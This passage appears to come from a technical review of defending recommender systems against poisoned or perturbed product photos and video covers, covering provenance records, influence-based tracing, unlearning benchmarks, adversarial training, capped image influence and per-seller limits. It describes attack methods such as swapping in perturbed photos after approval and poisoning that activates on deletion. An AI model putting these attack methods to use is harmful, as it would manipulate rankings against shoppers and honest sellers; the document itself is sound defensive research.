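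### Locking the picture after the first sales

Liu and Larson suggest barring merchants from changing an item's image once the item has started to collect interactions. This would stop a seller from building up sales with an honest photo and then replacing it with a corrupted one. It would also protect training jobs that pair current feature vectors with old purchases.

As they acknowledge, the rule leaves the cold-start period open to attack, and every item starts in that period. The problem is worst on second-hand sites, where an item may sell once and never leave it. An attacker can also finish probing before the first customer arrives, or probe with new listings.

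A strict lock would cause problems. Honest sellers replace photos when the packaging changes or when they take better ones. On a shared product page, someone could upload a bad picture, click on it from a second account and lock it in place. Starting the lock at the first verified purchase would make this attack more expensive. A softer rule, which might work even better, would let the seller change the displayed photo at any time but have the ranker keep using the old feature vector until the new photo passed screening. If the new vector were very far from the old one, the platform could treat the product as a new item with no sales history. For feeds, the lock has to apply to the platform's stored copy, since the image at a given web address can change even if the address doesn't.

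### Records that connect a picture to a model

To clean up after an attack, engineers have to trace an image through the system. They need to know which account uploaded it, when it was live, which encoder version turned it into which feature vector, which training runs used that vector, and which model versions those runs produced. Each run should also record the saved model it started from.

Most of this takes little space. Mercari had about 853 million listings in four months. At 32 bytes each, one SHA-256 hash per listing would take 27 gigabytes. For an encoder trained on a million sampled photos, a complete list of their hashes would take only 32 megabytes. Mercari's vectors of 128 numbers would need about 437 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping the exact pictures that the encoder processed would take roughly 168 terabytes before compression, so a platform might keep those only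 for as long as its longest training window.

### Tracing a bad result to its cause

Suppose an item appears in far too many people's recommendations and its own photo looks fine. The poison may be in other items' photos or in the histories of a few dozen accounts. Data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a result. The best-known kind, influence functions, estimates how an item's score $s$ would change if training had left out one example $z$ of $n$:

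$$\Delta s(z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla s^{\top}\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla s$ is how the score changes with each parameter, $\nabla\ell(z)$ is how the loss on the example changes with each parameter, and $\mathbf{K}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative result means the score depends on this example.

The estimates can be badly off for recommenders like those discussed here. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. Liu and Larson's recommenders learned 100 parameters per user. For the 34,244 users in Amazon Men, that is 3.4 million user parameters alone, learned from 254,870 interactions. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a corrected method and describe simple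 poisoning attacks that it detects but the standard method misses.

Tracing the poisoned data from a single bad result is harder still. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even advanced influence functions couldn't reliably trace one poisoned test example to the poisoned training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that other forensic methods need the gradients (the individual parameter updates) from training. Few platforms are likely to store these. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers seldom consider participants who deliberately manipulate their attribution scores.

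A platform should use attribution to pick suspect groups of data, then test them. It can test a group by training two small copies of the recommender, one with the group's data and one without, and comparing the item's hit rate. Groups based on shared payment accounts, image servers or photo hashes are better candidates than single examples, because each fake account may have very little effect alone.

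### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Deleting a listing removes the item from future recommendations but does not change the model's weights, including any shared weights that its photo helped adjust. The quickest repair is a rollback, in which engineers restore an older version of the model. This is mainly a temporary fix because the older version has not been trained on newer data, which hurts recently listed items most.

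Researchers judge other removal methods by comparing them with retraining from scratch without the bad data. For *ERASE*, a benchmark for removing data from recommenders, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies with millions of users. At these companies, deletions took effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, and one training run could take a day.

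Unlearning aims to get nearly the same result as retraining without the bad data, but faster, by adjusting the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen that data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. Each method was given every poisoned example and a tenth of the original training time, but none matched retraining across the different attacks. Continuing to train on clean data worked fairly well against an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, raising one classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. It typically failed against attacks on particular pictures, which are more like attacks that promote one item.

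They suggest that poison changes the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't undo the change. That would fit the worked example of a VBPR training step, where a feature that is rare in clean photos should be the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

Standard tests missed much of the remaining poison. To detect it, Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise $\xi$ to some training pictures and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they measured how well it lined up with $g$, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean picture's pixels:

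$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains nothing of the noise, $I$ averages zero over many pictures. A platform that fine-tunes its encoder could plant marked pictures like these in a test copy to check whether its own removal procedure works.

### Unlearning in recommenders

ERASE tests seven unlearning methods on recommenders. For the spam experiments, the researchers added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, then removed them 256 fake users at a time. Compared with a retrained model, the steadiest method, SCIF, ranged from 4.6% less accurate to 5.1% more accurate across the four datasets. Another method lost 99.9% of its accuracy on a dataset of shopping clicks. No method was reliable for every task, and most were too slow or too inaccurate to meet the standard for practical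 use, which was to run a thousand times faster than retraining with about the same accuracy.

But accuracy is a weak test of whether an attack's effect is gone, since VENOMREC hardly lowered accuracy on Clothing. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, instead measured the promoted item's top-10 hit rate. They poisoned TIGER, the recommender that generates semantic IDs, with a 1% bandwagon attack and then tried to remove it. The first row of the table gives the hit rate after retraining, and the other rows give the average distance from that rate, in percentage points.

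| | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate after retraining | 0.072% | 0.139% | 0.073% |
| Poisoned model, nothing removed | 0.902 | 0.168 | 0.221 |
| More training on clean data | 0.767 | 0.281 | 0.823 |
| SCIF | 1.309 | 0.467 | 1.232 |
| Their method, NAU | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.074 |

SCIF, the method with the steadiest accuracy, left the promoted item further from its proper position than doing nothing did. The two studies used different recommenders, so their results aren't a direct contradiction, but they are a good reason to measure the item's position directly.

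NAU trains the poisoned model further on four goals at once:

$$L=L_{\text{honest}}+a\,L_{\text{fake}}+b\,L_{\text{item}}+c\,L_{\text{similar}}$$

In order, the terms keep the model accurate on honest data, make the fake interactions less likely, push the promoted item below items that honest users chose, and protect similar items. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the last three terms count. In a separate test with deletion requests from 12 to 14 users, NAU took 3.7 seconds and retraining took almost five hours.

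NAU's small distances look less impressive when compared with the first row. An item that never appeared in anyone's top 10 would score exactly 0.072, 0.139 and 0.073, almost the same as NAU's distances, so hiding the item would do about as well on this measure. Hiding it may be fine when the seller is guilty, but not when someone else has promoted an innocent seller's product.

A better argument for unlearning is its effect on similar items. Suppressing one item can also hurt recommendations of others that share its semantic-ID codes. On Beauty, a simpler method kept overall accuracy at 97% of the retrained model's, but only 87% for items that shared the promoted item's first code. NAU raised the second figure to 108%. A figure above 100% isn't necessarily good, because NAU deliberately makes similar items more likely to be recommended, and these could include near-copies of the promoted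 product sold by the attacker.

All these tests remove interactions, not images. *TRU* (2026) develops an unlearning method for recommenders that use several kinds of content. The method beat the closest earlier one on all four measures of forgetting. No one seems to have tested whether such a method can undo the effect of a corrupted product photo.

### When some of the poison stays hidden

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of a training set. Even when defenders had identified 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining failed to remove the damage because the rest poisoned the new model. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most associated with the known bad examples, removed one type of backdoor when defenders knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. It can also make the model less accurate. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved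 the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Deletion can also set off an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds poisoned examples and others that cancel their effect, so the trained model looks normal. The attacker then asks for the cancelling examples to be deleted, and the poison takes effect when the model is updated. A seller could try something similar by deleting half of their listings. After a seller makes a large deletion, the platform should compare the hit rates of that seller's remaining items before and after the update.

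### One incident from alert to clean model

In this invented case, a marketplace retrains its ranker every seven days and uses a frozen encoder. On day 0, it trains version 10, and a new phone case goes live with an approved photo that the platform fetched from a link to the seller's server. On day 5, the seller replaces that photo with a perturbed copy whose feature vector resembles a popular handbag's. A nightly job fetches the new file without sending it for approval. The marketplace trains version 11 on day 7 and version 12 on day 14, both with the new photo's vector. On day 18, an alert shows that the phone case is in the top 20 recommendations for thousands of handbag shoppers.

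The engineer on duty compares the hash of the encoder's source file with the approved one and finds that they differ. She restores the approved vector, which ends the scoring-time manipulation. Under version 12, the phone case still has a top-20 hit rate of 0.05, compared with 0.001 under version 10, so the training data needs checking too. A search by payment account and image server finds 40 listings in three accounts, all with photos that changed on day 5.

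The training records show that only versions 11 and 12 were trained on the corrupted vectors, so the team returns version 10 to service that afternoon. It then replaces the corrupted vectors in the logs and drops the 40 items' clicks from day 5 onwards, since the promotion may have caused them. The team trains version 13 on the cleaned logs, starting from version 10's saved weights, and finishes on day 19. Before release, it checks the hit rates of the 40 items and of similar products, with both the approved and the perturbed photos. It also starts a full retraining for comparison.

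| Missing record | What the team can't find out | Cost in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approved file | Whether the photo changed after approval | People compare two photos that look the same |
| Copy of the file that the encoder read | What the seller's server supplied on day 5 | If the seller has restored the old photo, nobody can study the attack or search for similar files |
| Dates when each photo was live | Which clicks came from the promotion | The team discards 18 days of clicks instead of 13, or keeps bad ones |
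| Links between accounts | Which other listings belong to the attack | Up to 39 corrupted listings go into version 13 |
| Vectors used in each training run | Which model versions are affected | Every version since the item was listed is suspect: two here, about 100 for a two-year-old listing |
| Saved copy of version 10 | Which model is safe to use now | Version 12 stays in service while the team retrains from scratch |
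| Encoder version for each vector | Whether the photo or the encoder changed | The team recomputes old vectors before it can compare them |

If the marketplace had also fine-tuned its encoder on the corrupted photos, restoring the ranker alone wouldn't be enough, because a ranker trained on one encoder's vectors doesn't work properly with another's. The team would also have to restore the old encoder and recompute the vector of every item the newer one had processed before retraining the ranker.

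## Training and ranking so that one image counts for less

Some corrupted images will pass every check and reach the live model before anyone traces them. A platform can limit the harm in advance by training its ranker to react less to changes in an image, or by building in a cap on how much an image can add to a score. It can also limit poisoning by controlling how soon new images enter training and how much weight each seller's data gets.

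### Training against worst-case changes

Adversarial training means corrupting a model's inputs on purpose during training, so that it learns to rank well anyway. The best-known version for recommenders that use images is Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), by Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*. AMR starts from a trained VBPR model and simplifies the score to

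$$\hat{x}_{u,i}=p_u^{\top}(q_i+\mathbf{E}f_i)$$

where $p_u$ holds the user's factors, $q_i$ the item's factors and $f_i$ the feature vector of its image. For each training triple, AMR looks for the changes $\Delta$ to the two items' feature vectors, each of length at most $\epsilon$, that increase the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the ordinary loss and the loss under those changes together:

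$$\min_{\Theta}\max_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta,\Delta)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The worst changes are easy to find because the score is linear in the feature vector. They lower the chosen item's score by $\epsilon\lVert\mathbf{E}^{\top}p_u\rVert$ and raise the other item's score by the same amount, so the extra loss for one triple is

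$$-\ln\sigma\big(\hat{x}_{u,i}-\hat{x}_{u,j}-2\epsilon\lVert\mathbf{E}^{\top}p_u\rVert\big)$$

If the chosen item leads by 1 and the changes reduce that lead to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.51. Training can lower the loss again by widening the lead or by shrinking $\lVert\mathbf{E}^{\top}p_u\rVert$, which measures how far a change in image features can move user $u$'s scores.

Tang and colleagues changed feature vectors rather than pixels because changing pixels would have meant also training the encoder, which is slow and can overfit sparse click data. AMR therefore leaves the encoder as easy to fool as before. Even without training the encoder, AMR took about three times as long as VBPR for each pass through the data.

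Tang and colleagues found that AMR made recommendations more accurate and less sensitive to perturbations. On Amazon women's clothing, the strongest perturbation of the feature vectors cut VBPR's ranking quality by 68% and AMR's by 20%. On clean images from Pinterest, AMR raised the top-10 hit rate for images that users had chosen from 0.183 to 0.203. But these perturbations were meant to make recommendations worse in general, and the researchers didn't test whether a seller could still promote an item.

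Liu and Larson tested this, and AMR failed badly. Their insider attack, in which the attacker has the trained model, raised the top-5 hit rate of cold items on Amazon Men from 0.0013 to 0.7476, or from about 45 users per item to about 25,600. Under the same attack, the undefended VBPR model reached 0.2678. AMR also did worse on Tradesy.com, where the hit rate was 0.2858 for AMR and 0.0783 for VBPR. AMR was better than VBPR at finding products that users wanted, so it may have made more use of the photos, including the corrupted ones.

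There is some doubt about whether they tested quite the same method. Liu and Larson describe AMR as perturbing the model's parameters, whereas Tang and colleagues perturb the images' feature vectors. But Yin and colleagues also found that AMR gave almost no protection from pixel attacks. Its top-10 hit rate for products that users had chosen fell from 0.43 to 0.03 under a one-step attack and to zero under a many-step attack, much as VBPR's did. (Their second set of AMR results differs from this one by a constant factor, as their VBPR and DVBPR results do, so it isn't independent evidence.)

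The evidence for hardening the image encoder instead is poor. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) combined adversarially trained encoders with several recommenders. It gave attacks a higher score when the attacked products reached more top-20 lists. For AMR under a one-step attack, the adversarially trained encoders lowered that score from 1.28 to 0.71 on one dataset but raised it from 0.31 to 0.43 on another. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) cites work that found this approach ineffective for protecting visual recommenders.

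### Why AMR did well against edited video covers

AMR looks much better in the short-video study by Wang and colleagues, who tested it against REAP, their method of searching for the most effective edits to a video's cover and title. The ranker in this study uses a video's frames as well as its cover and title. Ranking quality in the table is NDCG@10, which is higher when a video that the user chose appears nearer the top of the first 10 results. Cold recall is the share of cases in which a new video that the user chose appears in the top 100.

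| Defence | REAP gain, percentile points | Ranking quality, established videos | Cold recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 0.0475 | 0.1133 |
| Training on random edits | 23.3 | 0.0463 | 0.1152 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 0.0413 | 0.1418 |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 0.0409 | 0.1135 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 0.0304 | 0.1485 |
| Ranking from frames only | 0 | 0.0210 | 0.1697 |

AMR removed nearly all of REAP's gain but reduced ranking quality by 36%. Because REAP has no access to the model's internals, it was weaker than Liu and Larson's insider attack.

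The other big difference is what else the model could use. Liu and Larson's cold items had only a photo. Wang and colleagues applied AMR's changes only to the features of the cover and title, so the model could lower its loss by relying more on the frames, and it apparently did. When they replaced half of a video with footage popular with the target audience, the video rose by 9.8 points under the undefended model, 24.6 under AMR and 23.6 under the frames-only model.

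A second experiment supports this explanation. When the ranker used only covers and titles, AMR reduced REAP's gain only from 32.0 to 30.4 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the changes allowed in training were a fifth as large (larger ones reduced accuracy too much). But this version is much closer to a typical product ranker, which uses a photo and a title. AMR is therefore unlikely to help a marketplace much unless the marketplace has another source of information about new items.

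The 36% loss may also be larger than a platform would have to accept, because it comes from using AMR for every video. A platform could use AMR only for new uploads and keep its ordinary ranker for the rest, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Training on both modalities, or on real edits

Untargeted Adversarial Training with Multimodal Coordination (UAT-MC), by Xian and colleagues, extends AMR to text. A platform can't know which item someone will promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. It perturbs the image and text features of both items in each triple, and adds a term that pushes the image and text perturbations in the same direction.

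UAT-MC worked well in Xian and colleagues' own tests. On Amazon Clothing, an attack with full access to the model raised the average top-50 hit rate of rarely bought items from 0.036% to 1.438%, or about 566 users per item. After UAT-MC, the same attack reached 0.038%, or about 15 users. The share of users with a correct recommendation in their top 10 fell from 3.84% to 3.33%, a relative loss of 13% that Xian and colleagues call minimal.

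The proposed explanation is that training against better coordinated attacks makes the model more robust, but the results only partly support this. Coordination hardly strengthened the attack, which reached 1.419% without it. Yet adding coordination to the training cut the attacked hit rate from 0.312% to 0.038%. On MMGCN, a recommender that learns from a graph of users and items, adding it made almost no difference. The coordination term may help VBPR for some other reason.

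These attacks also changed feature vectors directly, by at most 10% of their length. Wang and colleagues found that visible edits move the features much further than any limit that can be used in training without losing accuracy. This probably explains why 16.5 points of REAP's gain remained under UAT-MC.

They therefore built strategic training, which uses real edits. Before training, they prepared 12 edited versions for each of 8,000 pairings of an established video with an unrelated audience. Every three passes through the data, the current model picks the version that it would score highest for that audience. Training then minimises

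$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1\,\lvert\text{mean score change from the edit}\rvert+\lambda_2\max(0,\;\mu-\text{score rise from new footage})$$

The middle term penalises any rise or fall in the score caused by the edit. The last term requires the score to rise by at least $\mu$ when the video's footage itself changes to suit the audience.

With the ranker in the table, strategic training lowered ranking quality about as much as UAT-MC did and was no better against REAP. But in a ranker that also learns separate factors for each established video, it cut REAP's gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points and lowered ranking quality by only 1%. This result is a clear exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a ranker can't resist packaging edits without becoming a worse recommender.

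It also held up best against unfamiliar edits. When captions and fonts were left out of its training, REAP still gained 10.0 points, compared with 18.5 for an undefended ranker, 18.9 for AMR and 19.5 for UAT-MC. Wang and colleagues don't say which ranker they combined with AMR and UAT-MC here, but AMR's failure would be expected if they used the one without frames.

### What honest creators lose

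Strategic training penalises reactions in both directions because a penalty on rises alone also punishes honest edits, as described earlier. An honest creator who repeated the video's title on the cover lost 6.7 points under strategic training, compared with almost 40 under the one-sided penalty. The same edit lost 10.3 points with the undefended ranker, so strategic training reduced the loss. Under AMR and UAT-MC the loss was less than one point. Wang and colleagues tested only this honest edit, so a platform should also try subtitles, crops and colour correction before it adopts any of these methods.

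### Ranking a new video from its frames

Another approach is to use separate models for new and established videos, as Wang and colleagues do in Evidence-First Ranking (EFR). They do this because their best ranker for new videos, which used neither covers nor titles, was by far the worst for established ones (last row of the earlier table).

For a new video, EFR takes 16 frames spread over its length and blurs any text in them, so that a caption can't get in that way. An encoder turns the frames into vectors, and a small network converts their average into a vector $\hat{z}_i$ of length 1. The cover and title produce a second vector $r$, which the model scales to a length of at most 1. A gate $a$ between 0 and 1 reduces its effect if the packaging doesn't match the frames. With $h_u$ as the user's vector, also of length 1, and $c$ as the cap, the score is

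$$s(u,i)=h_u^{\top}\big(\hat{z}_i+c\,a\,r\big)$$

The limit on the packaging follows in two lines:

$$s(u,i)-h_u^{\top}\hat{z}_i=c\,a\,h_u^{\top}r$$

$$\lvert c\,a\,h_u^{\top}r\rvert\le c\,a\,\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert\le c$$

Suppose a video's frames alone give it a score of 0.31 for some user, and the cover and title can change that score by at most the cap of 0.02. The final score then stays between 0.29 and 0.33. Replacing the worst possible cover and title with the best could still raise it by 0.04, so the paper's introduction is slightly off in giving the cap as the limit for any edit.

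A limit on a video's score doesn't directly limit how many people see it. If a thousand videos score between 0.31 and 0.33 for that user, the edit could move the video past all of them. EFR therefore also calculates a limit on rank, by giving the video its highest possible score for each user and counting how many videos still score higher.

EFR scores new and established videos with different models, then combines them in one list. Each model ranks the whole catalogue, and EFR merges the rankings by percentile, so a new video in its model's top 1% competes with established videos in the top 1% of theirs. When Wang and colleagues merged standardised scores instead, new videos filled 46% of the top 10 and ranking quality fell by 34%.

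| Cap on packaging | REAP gain | Certified limit | Ranking quality, merged list | Cold recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | none | 0.0469 | 0.1133 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 |
| 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 |
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 |
| 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 |
| 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 |

With a cap of 0.02, REAP gained 5.4 points, where the most any packaging could have gained was 7.5 on average. Cold recall rose from 0.113 to 0.170, while the quality of the merged list fell by less than 4%. Wang and colleagues had chosen a cap of 0.1 before they saw any results, and with that cap REAP gained about as much as it did against strategic training. The figures change smoothly with the cap, though, so the better result at 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

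Most of the improvement in cold recall comes from ignoring covers and titles, since a cap of zero already gives 0.164. A platform that wants the simplest system could leave them out of the ranking of new videos and lose very little.

The cap doesn't improve accuracy on every dataset. On ShortVideo, a smaller collection from another platform, a cap of 0.02 reduced REAP's gain from 31.6 to 5.0 points with the SigLIP encoder but left cold recall unchanged. With CLIP, cold recall fell from 0.0294 to 0.0247.

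### What the cap doesn't cover

The limit applies only to packaging, so Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who changes the video itself by splicing in footage from a video popular with the target audience. Replacing 5% of the running time raised the video by 3.4 points, and replacing half raised it by 23.9. They argue that a ranker should respond to what a video contains, and that provenance checks should distinguish stolen footage from new footage.

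That seems right for long splices. For short ones, a platform should vary when it samples frames, because a clip of a second or two counts for a sixteenth of the video if a sampled frame falls within it.

In EFR, the ordinary ranker still scores established videos, including their packaging. A creator could upload an honest cover, wait until the video has enough views to count as established, and then replace the cover. Keeping the old feature vector until the new cover has passed screening would close most of this gap.

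The cap holds even if someone poisons the training data, because it is built into the model rather than learned. Poisoned data could still change $\hat{z}_i$ and $h_u$, which the cap does not limit.

The greatest obstacle for a marketplace is that a product listing may have no content separate from its advertisement. A listing for a dress has a photo, a title and a price, all supplied by the seller, and the photo is both the advertisement and the main evidence of what the dress looks like. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with slideshows and suggest a larger cap for them, which weakens the protection.

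Some shops have evidence that the seller can't easily change, such as a manufacturer's specifications, a barcode record or photos taken in the platform's own warehouse. They could calculate the main score from that evidence and let the seller's photo add a capped amount. A tight cap should reduce recommendation accuracy less for a phone shop than for a fashion shop, because images helped little with cold-start phones and accessories in He and McAuley's tests.

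A cap on an image's influence has to limit the size of the image's contribution, not just its weight. For example, the gate in Taobao Shangou's ranker does not limit the score if the image and text vector can be very long.

Reducing the role of images also has a security drawback. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues lists adding images and text among the ways to make a recommender less dependent on interaction data, which fake accounts can corrupt. A shop that tightly limits how much photos count therefore gives fake clicks more influence over any item that has them.

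### Guarantees against poisoned training data

A guarantee against poisoning has to hold whatever the attacker adds to the training data. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove one in *PORE* for recommenders that learn from ratings. PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. A few fake users will be missing from many of the samples, so they can't influence the recommenders trained on those samples.

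In one of PORE's test datasets, each small recommender learns from 200 of the 943 users. If an attacker adds one fake user, 79% of the small recommenders won't learn from it, and if the attacker adds five, 30% won't learn from any of them. From the recommenders' votes, PORE calculates a number $r$ for each user such that at least $r$ of the $N$ recommended items stay the same whatever ratings the fake users give. Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. But the main experiments used 100,000 small recommenders, which would be hard to do with a large multimodal model.

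PORE doesn't cover images, because its data are a table of ratings. Promotion is the aim of attacks such as *IndirectAD*, and Jia and colleagues state that PORE doesn't cover it either. If PORE guarantees that seven of a user's top ten items will remain, the attacker's product could still take one of the other three places for every user. A guarantee against promotion would have to limit how many users see the promoted item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

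A platform could apply the same idea to images by sampling sellers instead of users and training each small model on photos from a different group of sellers. This might limit poisoning, but not manipulation at scoring time, because all the models would receive the same corrupted photo when they voted.

### Holding new images out of training

A simpler precaution is to display and rank a new item straight away but keep its image and the clicks it attracts out of training for a few weeks. In both AMR's and EFR's experiments, the models ranked new items they had never trained on, so the delay needn't keep new items out of recommendations.

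The benefit depends on how quickly the platform discovers bad images. If it finds half of the remaining ones every $t$ days, the share still undiscovered after a delay of $d$ days is

$$2^{-d/t}$$

With $t=7$, a quarter of the perturbed images enter training after a 14-day delay, and about 6% do after a 28-day delay. A delay doesn't keep out images whose perturbations nobody ever notices.

The delay should start when the image is uploaded, not when the listing is created. In the invented phone-case incident, the seller swapped the photo on day 5 and the alert came on day 18. A 14-day delay on new images would have kept the perturbed photo out of both weekly training runs between those dates. A delay on new listings would have ended the day after the alert, but it wouldn't have applied to an older listing. The platform also has to stop using held-back items as the "not chosen" half of training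 pairs, because those images adjust the model too.

The drawback is that the model learns about new styles late and new items stay cold for longer, which matters most in fashion. Second-hand items often sell before the delay ends, but the platform can still train on their photos and sales afterwards.

### Limiting what each seller contributes

A platform can also limit the total weight of any one seller in training. If seller $k$ has $n_k$ purchases in the training data and the limit is $C$, each of those purchases gets the weight

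$$w_k=\min\left(1,\;\frac{C}{n_k}\right)$$

With a limit of 1,000 per seller, each purchase from a seller with 50,000 purchases counts as 0.02, while purchases from a seller with 200 keep full weight. This disadvantages large honest sellers, whose sales are some of the best evidence of what shoppers like.

The simplest limit for an encoder is a cap on the number of photo-title pairs it trains on from each seller. The attacks on encoders described earlier used 3, 125 and 300 poisoned pairs. With a cap of 10 pairs per seller, they would need 1, 13 and 30 sellers. The cap therefore makes a backdoor much harder to plant but does nothing against an attack on a single picture.

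Attackers will respond by opening more accounts. Liu and Larson warn that several merchants or fake merchant profiles could work together, so a single cap should apply to all accounts that share a payment account or an image server. The cap also has to cover buyers if the platform trains on their reviews, because VENOMREC's 39 accounts belonged to users, not sellers. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items a fake user can rate would strengthen PORE's guarantee, which is another reason to cap each buyer's contribution.

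### Choosing by type of platform

| Platform | Where to start | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Short video with informative footage | Rank new uploads from frames, with little or no weight on packaging | Spliced footage, later edits to established videos |
| Fashion and second-hand goods | Adversarial training on image and text, plus a delay before training on new images | A cold item's own photo when the model ranks it |
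| Electronics and other goods with reliable specifications | Score new items from specifications and cap the photo | False specifications, fake interactions |
| "Visually similar" lists | Price and category filters, plus a cap on each seller's pairs in encoder training | Photos that imitate a similar product at a similar price |
| Recommenders trained on reviews | A delay for review photos and a cap per buyer | Attackers with many old accounts |

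Fashion sites have the hardest choice because they depend most on photos and have the least to replace them with. UAT-MC and AMR both look far better in tests that change feature vectors directly than in tests that alter the images themselves. Before adopting either method, a fashion site should attack the trained model with altered images that have gone through its own upload process.

A useful first experiment for any other platform is to rank new items without the seller's images and measure how much accuracy drops. If the drop is small, the platform can cap the images' influence on ranking close to zero and skip adversarial training.
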